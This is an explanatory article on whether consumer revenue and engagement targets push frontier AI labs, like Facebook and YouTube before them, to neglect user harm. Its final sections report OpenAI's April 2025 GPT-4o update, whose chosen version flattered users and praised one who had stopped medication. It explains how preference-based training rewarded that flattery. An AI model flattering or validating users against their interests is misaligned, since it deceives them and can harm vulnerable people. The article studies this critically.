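# How consumer product revenue affects safety priorities at frontier AI labs

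## What consumer revenue is and how it could affect safety decisions

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Building and running these models costs the largest labs tens of billions of dollars a year. They recover part of that by selling access to businesses and software developers, and part through consumer revenue, which comes from individuals' use of a product through subscriptions, advertising or devices.

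A lab that depends on revenue from consumers has a reason to want them to use its products more. The worry is that such a lab will release models sooner, or make them more enjoyable, than it would if it gave safety its full weight. People had already raised the same worry about social media companies. Whether it applies to AI labs depends on how money, measurement and release decisions are connected inside a company, and there is a serious argument that consumer revenue has the opposite effect.

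### How the labs earn money

A subscriber on a given plan pays the same monthly fee whether they send three messages a day or three hundred, and heavy users cost more to serve, so a subscription business mainly needs people to renew. Advertising revenue grows with use, because every extra conversation is another place to show an ad. A device brings in money when it is sold, and later if its owner takes out a subscription or uses the lab's products more often.

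Business contracts usually cover a number of staff accounts. Developers who build a lab's model into their own software pay by the token, a fragment of a word, so their bills, like advertising revenue, rise with use. Unlike with advertising, the buyer sees the bill and can compare it with the work done, which few people do for their own chatbot use. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders in August 2026 that business customers had given up "tokenmaxxing", or letting staff run up AI use without showing results, and now looked at "cost per unit of intelligence".

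OpenAI's revenue has shifted substantially from consumers toward businesses in two years. Consumer subscriptions made up about 75% of its revenue in October 2024, according to 송 (2026), in *오픈AI CFO “기업 매출이 소비자 앞질렀다”…ARR 400억달러 두 분기 앞당겨졌다*. By the start of 2026, the split was 60% consumer and 40% business. OpenAI's CFO, Sarah Friar, had expected the two to be equal at the end of the year, but she said at a meeting in August that business revenue had already passed consumer revenue. 송 attributes this account to an unnamed attendee and writes that Bloomberg reported the figures first and CNBC confirmed them.

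*OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in November Friar put the split more modestly, at half each. Her other numbers fit that split. Third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, up nearly 50% from the previous quarter, with business revenue doubling and consumer revenue rising 20%. If each side brought in $5 billion, second-quarter revenue was about $4.2 billion from consumers and $2.5 billion from businesses, which also implies total growth of about 50%. By the same arithmetic, consumers provided over 60% of second-quarter revenue, so the crossing Friar announced in mid-August was at most a few weeks old at the time. "About half" is the safest description of OpenAI's consumer share in late 2026.

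Most of that half is subscriptions. Advertising reached an annualized $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), compared with about $50 billion for the whole company. Annualized revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so a strong shopping week inflates it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells mostly to businesses. Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, though the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising on older products, so their AI models are part of a larger consumer business that pays for them.

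In December 2026 OpenAI reported about 1.2 billion weekly users and 100 million paying subscribers. Roughly one user in twelve pays, as Faisal (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. The 100 million includes business plans, but OpenAI has not disclosed their share. The 50 million subscribers it announced in February were consumers only, so the two figures do not show that the paying base doubled. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* also gives 9 million paying business users for February. If the December total counts the same kind of business account, the paying base grew by about 70%.

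The eleven in twelve users who pay nothing still matter commercially. Some become subscribers, they are an audience for advertisers, and their conversations and clicks can help improve the product. A lab might therefore care about its number of users even in a year when few of them generate revenue.

### How labs measure use, and how use shapes models

Engagement is how often, how long and how regularly people use a product. The common measures are daily and weekly active users (the number of different people who use the product at least once in the period) and retention (the share of users who come back after a given time). A burst of publicity can raise active users for a week without raising retention. Both rise when a product gradually becomes part of people's routine.

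Companies run A/B tests to find out whether a change improves these numbers. They randomly assign users to different versions of a product and compare what the groups do. Because the assignment is random, a company can attribute any difference larger than ordinary noise to the change. With millions of users, it can detect effects too small for any individual to notice.

User data can also enter earlier, while the lab is still making the model. A language model first learns from a huge body of text, and post-training then shapes how it behaves toward users, including its tone, what it refuses, and how readily it disagrees. In one post-training method, people compare two answers to the same question, and the lab trains a second model to predict which answer people prefer. The lab then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The human judgments can come from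 hired raters, or from user signals such as thumbs-up clicks and choices between two answers in the product.

People like agreement, so user signals can reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. Training on these signals can create flattery, whereas an A/B test can only pick the more flattering of two existing versions.

### Two kinds of safety

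"Safety" covers two problems, which a consumer business affects in different ways. User-harm safety means preventing harm to the people who use a product, such as emotional dependence, delusions encouraged by a chatbot, or self-harm. Catastrophic-risk safety means preventing large-scale harm from AI, such as misuse that could cause mass casualties (for example, getting help with a biological weapon) or loss of human control over AI systems.

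Consumer revenue is directly connected to user harm. The trait that brings people back, such as warmth or constant agreement, may also hurt some of them, and the team that tunes it also watches the retention figures. Catastrophic risk has little to do with whether a chatbot is pleasant, but consumer revenue could still affect it less directly, through a launch date that leaves testers less time or a decision to give scarce computing power to a popular feature instead of safety research. Business revenue could have the same effects, since a lab that sells only to banks can also rush a model out. Proof that consumer revenue distorts the tuning of a chatbot would therefore be weak evidence about how the same lab handles a model that can help design a pathogen.

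### From revenue to a release decision

The hypothesis that consumer revenue works against safety has four steps:

1. Revenue depends on usage.
2. Usage therefore becomes a target for staff.
3. The target decides which version of a model ships.
4. Harms that nobody measures carry no weight in that decision.

Consumer revenue could affect safety decisions even if nobody at a lab wants to hurt users or is careless about them. This makes the explanation more plausible than one based on greed, and the effect harder to spot from outside the lab.

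Any of these steps can fail. Flat subscription fees weaken the link between revenue and usage, as does a shift toward business customers. A company can report user numbers to investors without letting them determine its launch decisions. Staff who try a new model and dislike it can object without metrics to support them, and managers can take those objections seriously. The hypothesis holds only if managers regularly put measured gains ahead of such objections.

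OpenAI, at least, has treated usage as a target. It aimed for one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but missed, and losing subscribers remained a challenge, according to *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). In August 2026, it announced that it had more than a billion (OpenAI, 2026). In December, its president told staff to treat near-term revenue as the main metric instead of weekly users, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). A target establishes only the second step, and any effect on particular releases needs separate evidence.

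### Why strong rewards draw effort from unmeasured work

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, sets out economists' standard account of how this happens inside an organization. One of its motivating cases was the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Curiosity is harder to measure than test scores, so critics feared that teachers would drill for the test and neglect qualities like curiosity.

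In the simplest version of the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks. The employer values both but can measure only task 1. It pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured output on that task. More effort on one task makes additional effort on the other more tiring. The worker adds effort to each task until the reward for doing more no longer justifies the strain. If the employer raises the bonus, the worker puts more effort into task 1. Effort on task 2 then becomes more tiring while its reward stays the same, so the worker does less of it.

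An employer who understands this will hold the bonus down. Holmström and Milgrom derive the best rate:

bonus rate = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r × σ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how fast each task's marginal cost rises with its own effort. The denominator contains the worker's dislike of risk (r) and the noise in the measurement (σ²), two older reasons for weak bonuses. The second task adds the subtraction in the numerator. If there is no noise, B₁ is 10 and C₁₂/C₂₂ is one half, the best bonus rate is 10 when task 2 is worth nothing to the employer and 4 when B₂ is 12. When B₂ is 20, the employer should pay no bonus at all, even though it can measure task 1 perfectly.

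At a lab, task 1 would be increasing usage and task 2 would be looking for harms that no test yet covers. The "bonus" includes pay, promotions, computing power and executives' attention. The model suggests three remedies. The employer can weaken the reward for growth, find a way to measure the neglected work, or give the two tasks to different people so that nobody has to trade one against the other. A safety team with its own authority is roughly an example of the third remedy.

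The comparison is limited because Holmström and Milgrom assume an employer who wants both tasks done and can go wrong only in designing the reward. If a lab's leaders do not value task 2, better measurement will not help much, because they would ignore the result.

### An invented example

Suppose a lab has two candidate versions of its chatbot (all numbers here are invented). Both score 97% on the lab's existing safety tests, which check for things like instructions for making weapons. The lab gives each version to one million randomly chosen users. After four weeks, 60.0% of version A's users are still active, compared with 61.2% of version B's. That is a 2% relative improvement in retention, or 12,000 more people per million, and with groups this large it is about seventeen times the random error. Version B also flatters people more, but the lab has no test for flattery.

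| | Version A | Version B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on existing safety tests | 97% | 97% |
| Users still active after four weeks | 60.0% | 61.2% |
| Endorses a user's false belief or bad plan | 8% (untested) | 19% (untested) |

The lab's rule is to ship the version with the best retention among those that pass the safety tests, so it ships version B. It does so without anyone having decided that flattery was acceptable or having presented an incorrect figure in the launch meeting.

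The lab could also test for flattery. Evaluators would write a thousand prompts in which a user states a false belief or describes a bad plan, then count how often each version endorses it. If versions above a 10% limit could not ship, version B would fail at 19% and version A would pass at 8%, so the lab would ship version A. It would give up the extra 12,000 users per million, at least until it found a version C that kept some of the gain and stayed under the limit. The test would therefore give the product team a reason to reduce flattery.

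The power to block a release matters as much as the measurement. If the flattery score were only advice, someone would have to weigh eleven percentage points of flattery, which have no agreed dollar value, against a retention gain that the finance department can convert into dollars. Version B might well ship anyway. The test also protects only against the harm it covers, so if version B left lonely users more dependent on it, the lab would again face a harm it hadn't measured.

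### The case for the opposite effect

Consumer businesses depend on trust, because subscribers can cancel at the end of the month and a single terrible story can damage the worldwide reputation of a company with a billion users. Journalists, parents, courts and regulators can examine a consumer product more easily than a model used inside an insurer's claims department, because anyone can open an account and try it. A lab with many users also learns about failures sooner, because more people run into them. On this view, a lab with consumer revenue has more motive to invest in user safety, and more information to guide that investment, than a lab that sells to businesses.

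Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in 1981 that a company selling to repeat customers will maintain quality, even if no contract requires it, as long as the future profits from those customers exceed what it would save by cheating them once. If safety is part of the quality that keeps customers, then in the Holmström and Milgrom model retention would partly measure safety, and rewarding retention would pull effort toward both tasks.

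But Klein and Leffler's argument assumes that customers find out when quality is bad. A user whose chatbot gives dangerous medical advice may find out and leave. A user who enjoys being flattered, or who has come to depend on the chatbot for company, may stay longer because of the harm. So the trust argument is strongest for harms that users notice and blame on the product, and weak for harms that feel pleasant, unless lawsuits or press coverage bring those harms to users' attention. The incentive to keep users' trust gives even less protection against catastrophic risk, because the victims may never have used the product and the damage would be done before customers could react.

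### What else could explain the same behavior

If a lab cut its testing short or shipped a model that flattered people, consumer revenue would be only one possible cause. Competition could also be the cause, since a lab that expects a rival to launch next week may hurry regardless of who its customers are. The need for capital could have the same effect. According to Constantin, OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and has struggled to close a $20 billion funding round. A company in that position needs growth of almost any kind. Leadership could also be the cause, since some executives would take more risk than others in any business.

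These explanations make different predictions. If the cause is competition, shortened testing should cluster around rivals' launches, and labs that sell to businesses should shorten testing too. If the cause is capital, pressure should rise before funding rounds and stock market listings, then ease once the money arrives. If the cause is leadership, behavior should change when a lab's leaders change but its sources of revenue do not, and the same leaders should have behaved the same way before they had a consumer product.

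If consumer revenue affects safety decisions, it should leave distinctive evidence. The most direct evidence would be internal records showing that a company gave more weight to a retention or usage figure than to a specific safety objection. It would also be evidence if the version of a model in a company's consumer app flattered people more than the version it sold to developers. Comparisons between labs are of limited use because there are only a handful of labs and they differ in nearly every way.

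The causes can also work together. Investors may supply capital because they see user growth, in which case a lab's need for money gives it a reason to expand its consumer business. Isolating the effect of consumer revenue would therefore require knowing what the same lab, with the same investors and rivals, would have done if its main customers had been businesses. OpenAI's move from three-quarters consumer revenue to about half comes close to testing this. If the hypothesis is right, its treatment of user harm should have improved as the consumer share fell. But lawsuits, new rivals and a planned stock market listing in the same two years could also have changed its behavior.

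## Facebook and YouTube: engagement targets and the work of reducing harm

Social media companies had to choose between engagement and harm reduction years before AI labs did, and far more of their internal records are public. Facebook is the best-documented case, mainly because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied a large collection of internal documents and gave them to US authorities and journalists in 2021. In some of the documents, staff describe a specific harm, propose a fix, and note why a manager turned it down. Nobody outside the AI labs has a comparable collection of AI lab documents.

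### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

Facebook's users spend most of their time there in the News Feed, a scroll of posts that an algorithm orders for each person. In 2020 the company earned nearly all of its $86 billion in revenue by selling its users' attention to advertisers, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents.

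In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the feed would favor interaction between friends and family. He presented this as a sacrifice, saying that people would spend less time on Facebook but that the time would do them more good, because research had linked passive video watching to lower well-being. According to staff memos, the company was also motivated by a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017 and by employees' fear that users would eventually leave.

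The company called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and used a point system to track it:

| Interaction with a post | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the score according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

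These points did not depend on whether an interaction was friendly. Later in 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, an online publisher, emailed a Facebook official about one of its posts, which listed things that white people are "guilty of saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race, while BuzzFeed's posts about self-care and animals were struggling to reach an audience. If every comment on the post counted as significant and every share as a bare reshare, those interactions were worth 545,000 points before multipliers, the same as 545,000 likes.

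Peretti had a commercial reason to complain, but Facebook's own researchers came to the same view. They found that publishers and political parties were rewriting their posts to provoke outrage, because outrage brought comments. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80%. Researchers also wrote that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares."

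The change worked by the company's own measures. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly, and the number of daily active people had mostly improved in tests in August 2018. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful, though many said in surveys that summer that the quality of their feeds had gone down.

Facebook was amplifying divisions that, as its spokesman pointed out to Hagey and Horwitz, it did not create. Its ranking problems also began before the 2018 formula. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020), a 2016 presentation by a Facebook researcher found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups, and the company had realized that its algorithms were responsible for the groups' growth.

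### Fixes that had to leave engagement intact

Facebook had an "integrity" team that worked to improve the quality and trustworthiness of what people saw. Its data scientists traced part of the problem of unreliable content to a feature called downstream MSI. The algorithm predicted how many people would comment on or share a post as it passed along a chain of reshares, and promoted posts predicted to have long, busy chains. Early tests showed that weakening this feature for political and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

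Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other kinds of content. She told colleagues in a memo that he was open to testing it, but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The memo is her account of a meeting, but she wrote it at the time for people who had to act on it. It is about as direct as this kind of evidence gets, because it records a chief executive making a fix for a known harm conditional on an engagement figure.

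*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes a second case from later the same year, a series of experiments that employees named "P(Bad for the World)", where P stands for probability. Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to call a post bad if it had reached many people. Facebook trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, and had the News Feed rank those posts lower.

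In early tests, objectionable posts became less visible, but people also opened Facebook less often. The company called these visits "sessions," and its executives watched the number closely. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," according to an internal summary. The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts, but less strongly. Facebook approved this weaker version, which left more objectionable content in people's feeds than the first but did not reduce sessions or time spent.

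Roose and colleagues give no figure for the lost sessions, so we can't tell whether Facebook refused to give up 0.1% of its visits or 5%. Either way, Facebook clearly put engagement first, and the integrity team reduced harm as far as it could without letting engagement fall below a set minimum. The lab in the invented example of two chatbots did the reverse, picking the version with the best retention among those that passed its safety tests. Facebook's staff could still do useful work, and some of it shipped, but they could not ship anything that made people want to use Facebook less, even if people used it less because there was less outrage on it.

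Facebook disputed this picture. Its spokesman Joe Osborne told Roose and colleagues that the company never changed the News Feed "solely" because of the effect on time spent. This doesn't rule out that time spent decided some close cases. People with knowledge of the discussions also described a political motive. They said policy staff blocked or narrowed two other tools because the tools would have mostly affected right-wing publishers or their readers. One would have told users that they had interacted with false news, and the other would have demoted posts that provoked many hateful comments. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, denied that political concerns or lost usage had stopped either one. He said the first was less effective than hoped and the second could punish publishers for comments they hadn't written. If the employees were right, the cause was fear of a political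 backlash, which a company with a different source of revenue might have felt too.

### The angry reaction

Reducing harm did not always lower engagement on Facebook. In 2017 its ranking algorithm began to count each emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes. According to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post investigation of the same internal documents, staff suspected early on that this would promote abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news.

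Facebook first cut the value of all reactions in 2018, to four likes. In 2019 staff proposed making "angry" and some other reactions worth one like or nothing, but the company dropped a worldwide version at the last minute. It later cut all reactions to one and a half likes, and in September 2020 it set "angry" to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. Users' activity did not change.

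That last finding comes from one internal document, and Facebook was adjusting other signals around the same time (it raised "love" and "sad" to two likes and stopped counting one-character comments), so the change to the angry reaction may not explain the whole result. Still, the result is plausible because people rarely used the angry reaction. They clicked it 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes and 11 billion "love" reactions. Even at the original five points each, a week of angry reactions was worth about 2.1 billion points, while likes and "love" reactions together were worth 118 billion. Facebook could remove a signal that small without changing much of what kept people coming back. The "bad for the world" model, in contrast, demoted the kind of post that reached the most people.

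Whether reducing harm lowers engagement therefore depends on the fix, and a company has to test each one to find out. Lost engagement also doesn't explain the delay, because this fix didn't reduce engagement. A staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution" had won in 2019, when managers chose not to treat some emotions differently from others. A company that assumes every safety measure lowers engagement may wait years to adopt one that doesn't.

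### YouTube's billion hours

YouTube once promoted videos largely by the number of views they attracted. That rewarded misleading titles, because a click counted even if the viewer left after ten seconds. In 2012 its managers concluded that the more people watched, the more ads YouTube could run. They set a company-wide goal of one billion hours of viewing a day, and engineers rewrote the recommendation system to pursue it, according to *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant* (Bergen, 2019), a Bloomberg article drawing on interviews with more than twenty current and recent employees. Susan Wojcicki, who took over as chief executive in 2014, when YouTube was a third of the way to the goal, said it gave technical staff a "North Star". YouTube reached the goal in October 2016. By 2019, recommendations accounted for about 700 million of the hours watched each day,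 according to WBUR (2019).

Watch time was a better measure than views because people stop watching videos that lied about their subject, but they also keep watching videos that enrage them. Paul Covington, one of the engineers who built the new system, said at a 2017 conference that the engineers raised whichever number a separate product division chose. "So it's not really left up to us," he said. A former senior manager told Bergen that staff had been so focused on hitting their goals that they may never have looked beyond them.

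Some employees proposed limits on what YouTube promoted. Before he left Google in 2016, the privacy engineer Yonatan Zunger suggested a middle category for videos that came close to breaking the rules, which YouTube would keep hosting but stop recommending. YouTube's head of policy rejected the idea. In February 2018, after a video calling survivors of a school shooting "crisis actors" went viral on the site's trending page, policy staff suggested limiting that page to vetted news sources. Management rejected this too. Bergen's source didn't know why, but recalled that YouTube was then trying to increase viewing of news videos.

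Micah Schaffer, who wrote YouTube's early content rules, recalled that the site responded differently to videos praising anorexia when it was still losing money. Moderators put age limits on the videos, removed them from recommendations or deleted them. This is one former employee's recollection of a much smaller company, but YouTube had evidently already used the tool that Zunger later asked for.

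In January 2019, more than two years after rejecting Zunger's idea, YouTube adopted it under the name "borderline content". As a result, it stopped recommending a video titled "Every cancer can be cured in weeks", which already had more than seven million views. The company denied that it had put engagement above everything else, and said that since 2017 its recommendations had used a "responsibility" measure that included viewer satisfaction surveys.

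Google's leadership also blocked at least one plan that would have strengthened the incentive to pursue engagement. In October 2017 Wojcicki proposed paying video makers according to how many people watched and for how long, even when no ads ran. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, turned it down, partly because he thought it could push viewers further into one-sided content, according to two people familiar with the exchange. A third said the worry was that the payments would become too complicated.

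It is less certain how much extreme viewing the recommendations caused. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) points out that later studies found people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. Some viewers may simply have wanted the videos.

### What people click and what they say they want

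An engagement target serves people if they want what they click on. Milli and colleagues tested this on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 recruited users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Both timelines reflected the user's choice of whom to follow, so the comparison isolated the effect of the ranking. Participants rated the tweets in random order, which kept them from judging one timeline as a block.

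The table shows how much the engagement timeline differed from the chronological one, measured in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely the ratings normally vary.

| Rating | Difference |
| --- | --- |
| Anger in all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger in political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents after reading | −0.17 SD |
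| Reader wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking. Users slightly preferred the tweets it chose overall, but they valued the political tweets it chose less than the ones they would have seen without it. The gap between what people clicked on and what they wanted was therefore confined to political tweets, and a company looking only at average satisfaction would have missed it.

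When Milli and colleagues rebuilt each timeline from the tweets that users said they valued, anger and hostility fell, but mostly because tweets from the other political side disappeared, which is a drawback of relying on what people say they want. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and ratings of single tweets don't prove lasting harm. Three experiments on consenting Facebook and Instagram users around the 2020 election changed what people saw and how much they engaged, but did not notably affect their political attitudes over three months, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*.

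### The 2026 trials over harm to young users

Thousands of individuals, school districts and governments have since sued Meta (Facebook's parent company), YouTube, TikTok and Snap in American courts over a different harm, to the mental health of children and teenagers. A US law known as Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiffs' lawyers in the first Los Angeles trial focused on design features intended to increase engagement, such as autoplay.

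In March 2026 a jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman who said she became addicted as a child. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. Meta and YouTube deny designing their products to addict young people and say they have acted to make them safe. YouTube also argued that it is not social media. In June the judge refused to grant a new trial. Both companies appealed in July, so a higher court could still overturn the verdict.

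It remains the only verdict in the Los Angeles series. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that the next two teenagers whose cases the court selected settled or dropped their claims. Meta settled with both plaintiffs in the trial due to begin in late October. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap settled on November 2, ending that trial during jury selection. In October a New Mexico judge also ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, but that case was about misleading Facebook users on privacy and hate speech. Meta has said it will appeal.

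The largest settlement came in August, days into a federal trial brought by four states. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay states and territories $12 billion, and roughly $5 billion more if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept comparable obligations. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. It will limit users under 18 to two hours a day by default, restrict their late-night use and hide like counts, according to *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (ABC7 New York, 2026). The deal does not cover infinite scroll, which loads new posts for as long as a person keeps swiping.

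Meta will lengthen the night-time block and tighten the daily cap only if its competitors are bound by similar rules. This fits the explanation that competition drives companies to neglect safety, since teenagers blocked from one platform at ten o'clock may just move to another app. But it also fits the engagement explanation, because losing those hours matters to Meta only if they are valuable. The jury's verdict doesn't show which explanation is right either, because it settled who was negligent toward one user. The Facebook memos show how managers weighed a particular fix against a particular metric.

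### How far the comparison with AI labs goes

An AI lab could easily end up making decisions the way Facebook and YouTube did. YouTube engineers increased the metric they were given, and Facebook employees who wanted to reduce harm had to do so without lowering engagement. This can happen at any company that has a main metric and routinely runs A/B tests, whatever it sells.

Flat subscription fees give an AI lab a reason to discourage some heavy use, because it raises computing costs. Facebook, which relied on advertising, had no such reason. But this difference protects users less than it first appears. In 2018 Facebook knowingly accepted less time spent on its platform while trying to stop people from drifting away, and a drop in how often people opened the app counted against the stronger "bad for the world" model. A subscription business also needs people to keep opening its app so that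 they renew. If a lab sells advertising as well, longer use can be profitable, as long as the ads bring in more than the extra answers cost.

A chatbot also writes its own content. Much of the damage from Facebook's ranking came from how publishers responded to it, such as the Polish party that turned to negative posts once it saw what spread. A chatbot has no outside publishers to influence in this way, and a lab can change what the chatbot writes through training, whereas Facebook could mostly only promote, demote or remove what others had written. A lab would also find it harder to argue in court that somebody else was responsible for the words. But outsiders are less likely to notice a problem. Peretti could see which of his posts were spreading, and Milli and colleagues could compare two timelines side by side. A flattering answer appears in one private conversation, and the person who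 receives it doesn't see what a more honest model would have written.

The comparison is of very little use for catastrophic risk. Facebook's staff were dealing with harms that were already widespread enough for surveys to detect, and that a later change to the formula could reduce. A lab deciding whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon has to act before there is any harm to measure. The closest parallel is in staffing. At the end of 2017, a year after YouTube reached its billion hours, fewer than 20 people worked in the unit overseeing its content policies, according to a former employee who told Bergen that they had to "fight tooth and nail" for more.

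## The April 2025 ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Users complained that it praised almost anything they said, and OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28. The company had faced the same kind of choice as Facebook's managers. Some of its testers thought something was wrong with the model, but OpenAI released it because users in an A/B test liked it.

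OpenAI had published two explanations by May 2. Much of the remaining evidence comes from current and former employees. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in The New York Times, draws on interviews with more than 40 of them. Some spoke with the company's approval and others on condition of anonymity.

### Replika and the early warnings

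OpenAI's staff were arguing about emotional dependence on chatbots before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 the company let outside developers build its language model into their products, including Replika, an app for creating AI friends. Many users fell in love with their companions, according to Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI. Steven Adler, who worked on safety and policy research at OpenAI, recalled that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. His colleague Gretchen Krueger tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicide and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

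Krueger and some colleagues thought it was risky to let Replika use the model. Others replied that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for "adult content". Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

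Sam Altman was OpenAI's chief executive both during the Replika dispute and in 2025, so the dispute offers a rough check on whether leadership explains the company's later behavior. Under him, OpenAI became stricter about companion apps when the app belonged to someone else and OpenAI had no consumer product. This is evidence against the leadership explanation, but it is weak because losing one developer probably cost OpenAI little, and the company hired thousands of people between the dispute and 2025.

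### How return visits became a yardstick

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 as a quick demonstration and knew little about how people were using it. In early 2023 it hired an audience measurement company, which it later bought, to track the chatbot's hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use. Nick Turley, a product manager who had worked at Dropbox and Instacart and who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, said the decision was controversial. Until then OpenAI had judged its work by whether a new demonstration impressed people, and some colleagues asked him why it mattered whether anyone used ChatGPT.

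By April 2025, the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure for the product team. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, defended it as a sign that ChatGPT "is useful enough to come back to". That is probably true for most users, but a student returning with another chemistry question raises the rate just as much as someone who can no longer get through an evening without the chatbot.

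OpenAI's safety researchers had just found a reason to worry about frequent use. In fall 2024, they and a team at MIT analyzed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. That doesn't prove heavy use harmed them, because people who are already lonely may turn to a chatbot more often.

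The findings appeared online in March 2025. The safety researchers thought of suggesting a break to people in very long sessions, but they weren't sure how hard to push the product team. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some people at the company thought the study was too small and poorly designed. The idea made no progress for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected. So in the month before the update, one group at OpenAI had tentative evidence that the heaviest users were doing worst, while another treated frequent use as a success, and only the second group's numbers influenced the decision about what to release.

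### How the version called HH won

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o since its release in May 2024, all focused on personality and helpfulness. For the April update, engineers made many candidate versions with slightly different training recipes. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then A/B tested those with some users. Staff called the winning version HH. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

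HH also had to go through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the check. A member of the team said HH felt off to them. It was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem as one of sycophancy.

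OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Altman announced that it had improved "both intelligence and personality". In its longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It said it launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and that this was "the wrong call".

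Users soon found that ChatGPT said a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. Other reports were more worrying. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a review of the episode by four former government technologists, reports that when one user told ChatGPT they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, it replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

People liked HH in the A/B test, where each person saw compliments only in their own conversation and had no reason to think everyone else was getting them too. After the release, people posted their conversations, saw that ChatGPT was calling all of them geniuses, and mocked it. The loudest critics online were also not a random sample of users, so HH may have continued to please many people who never complained.

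### How the training rewarded flattery

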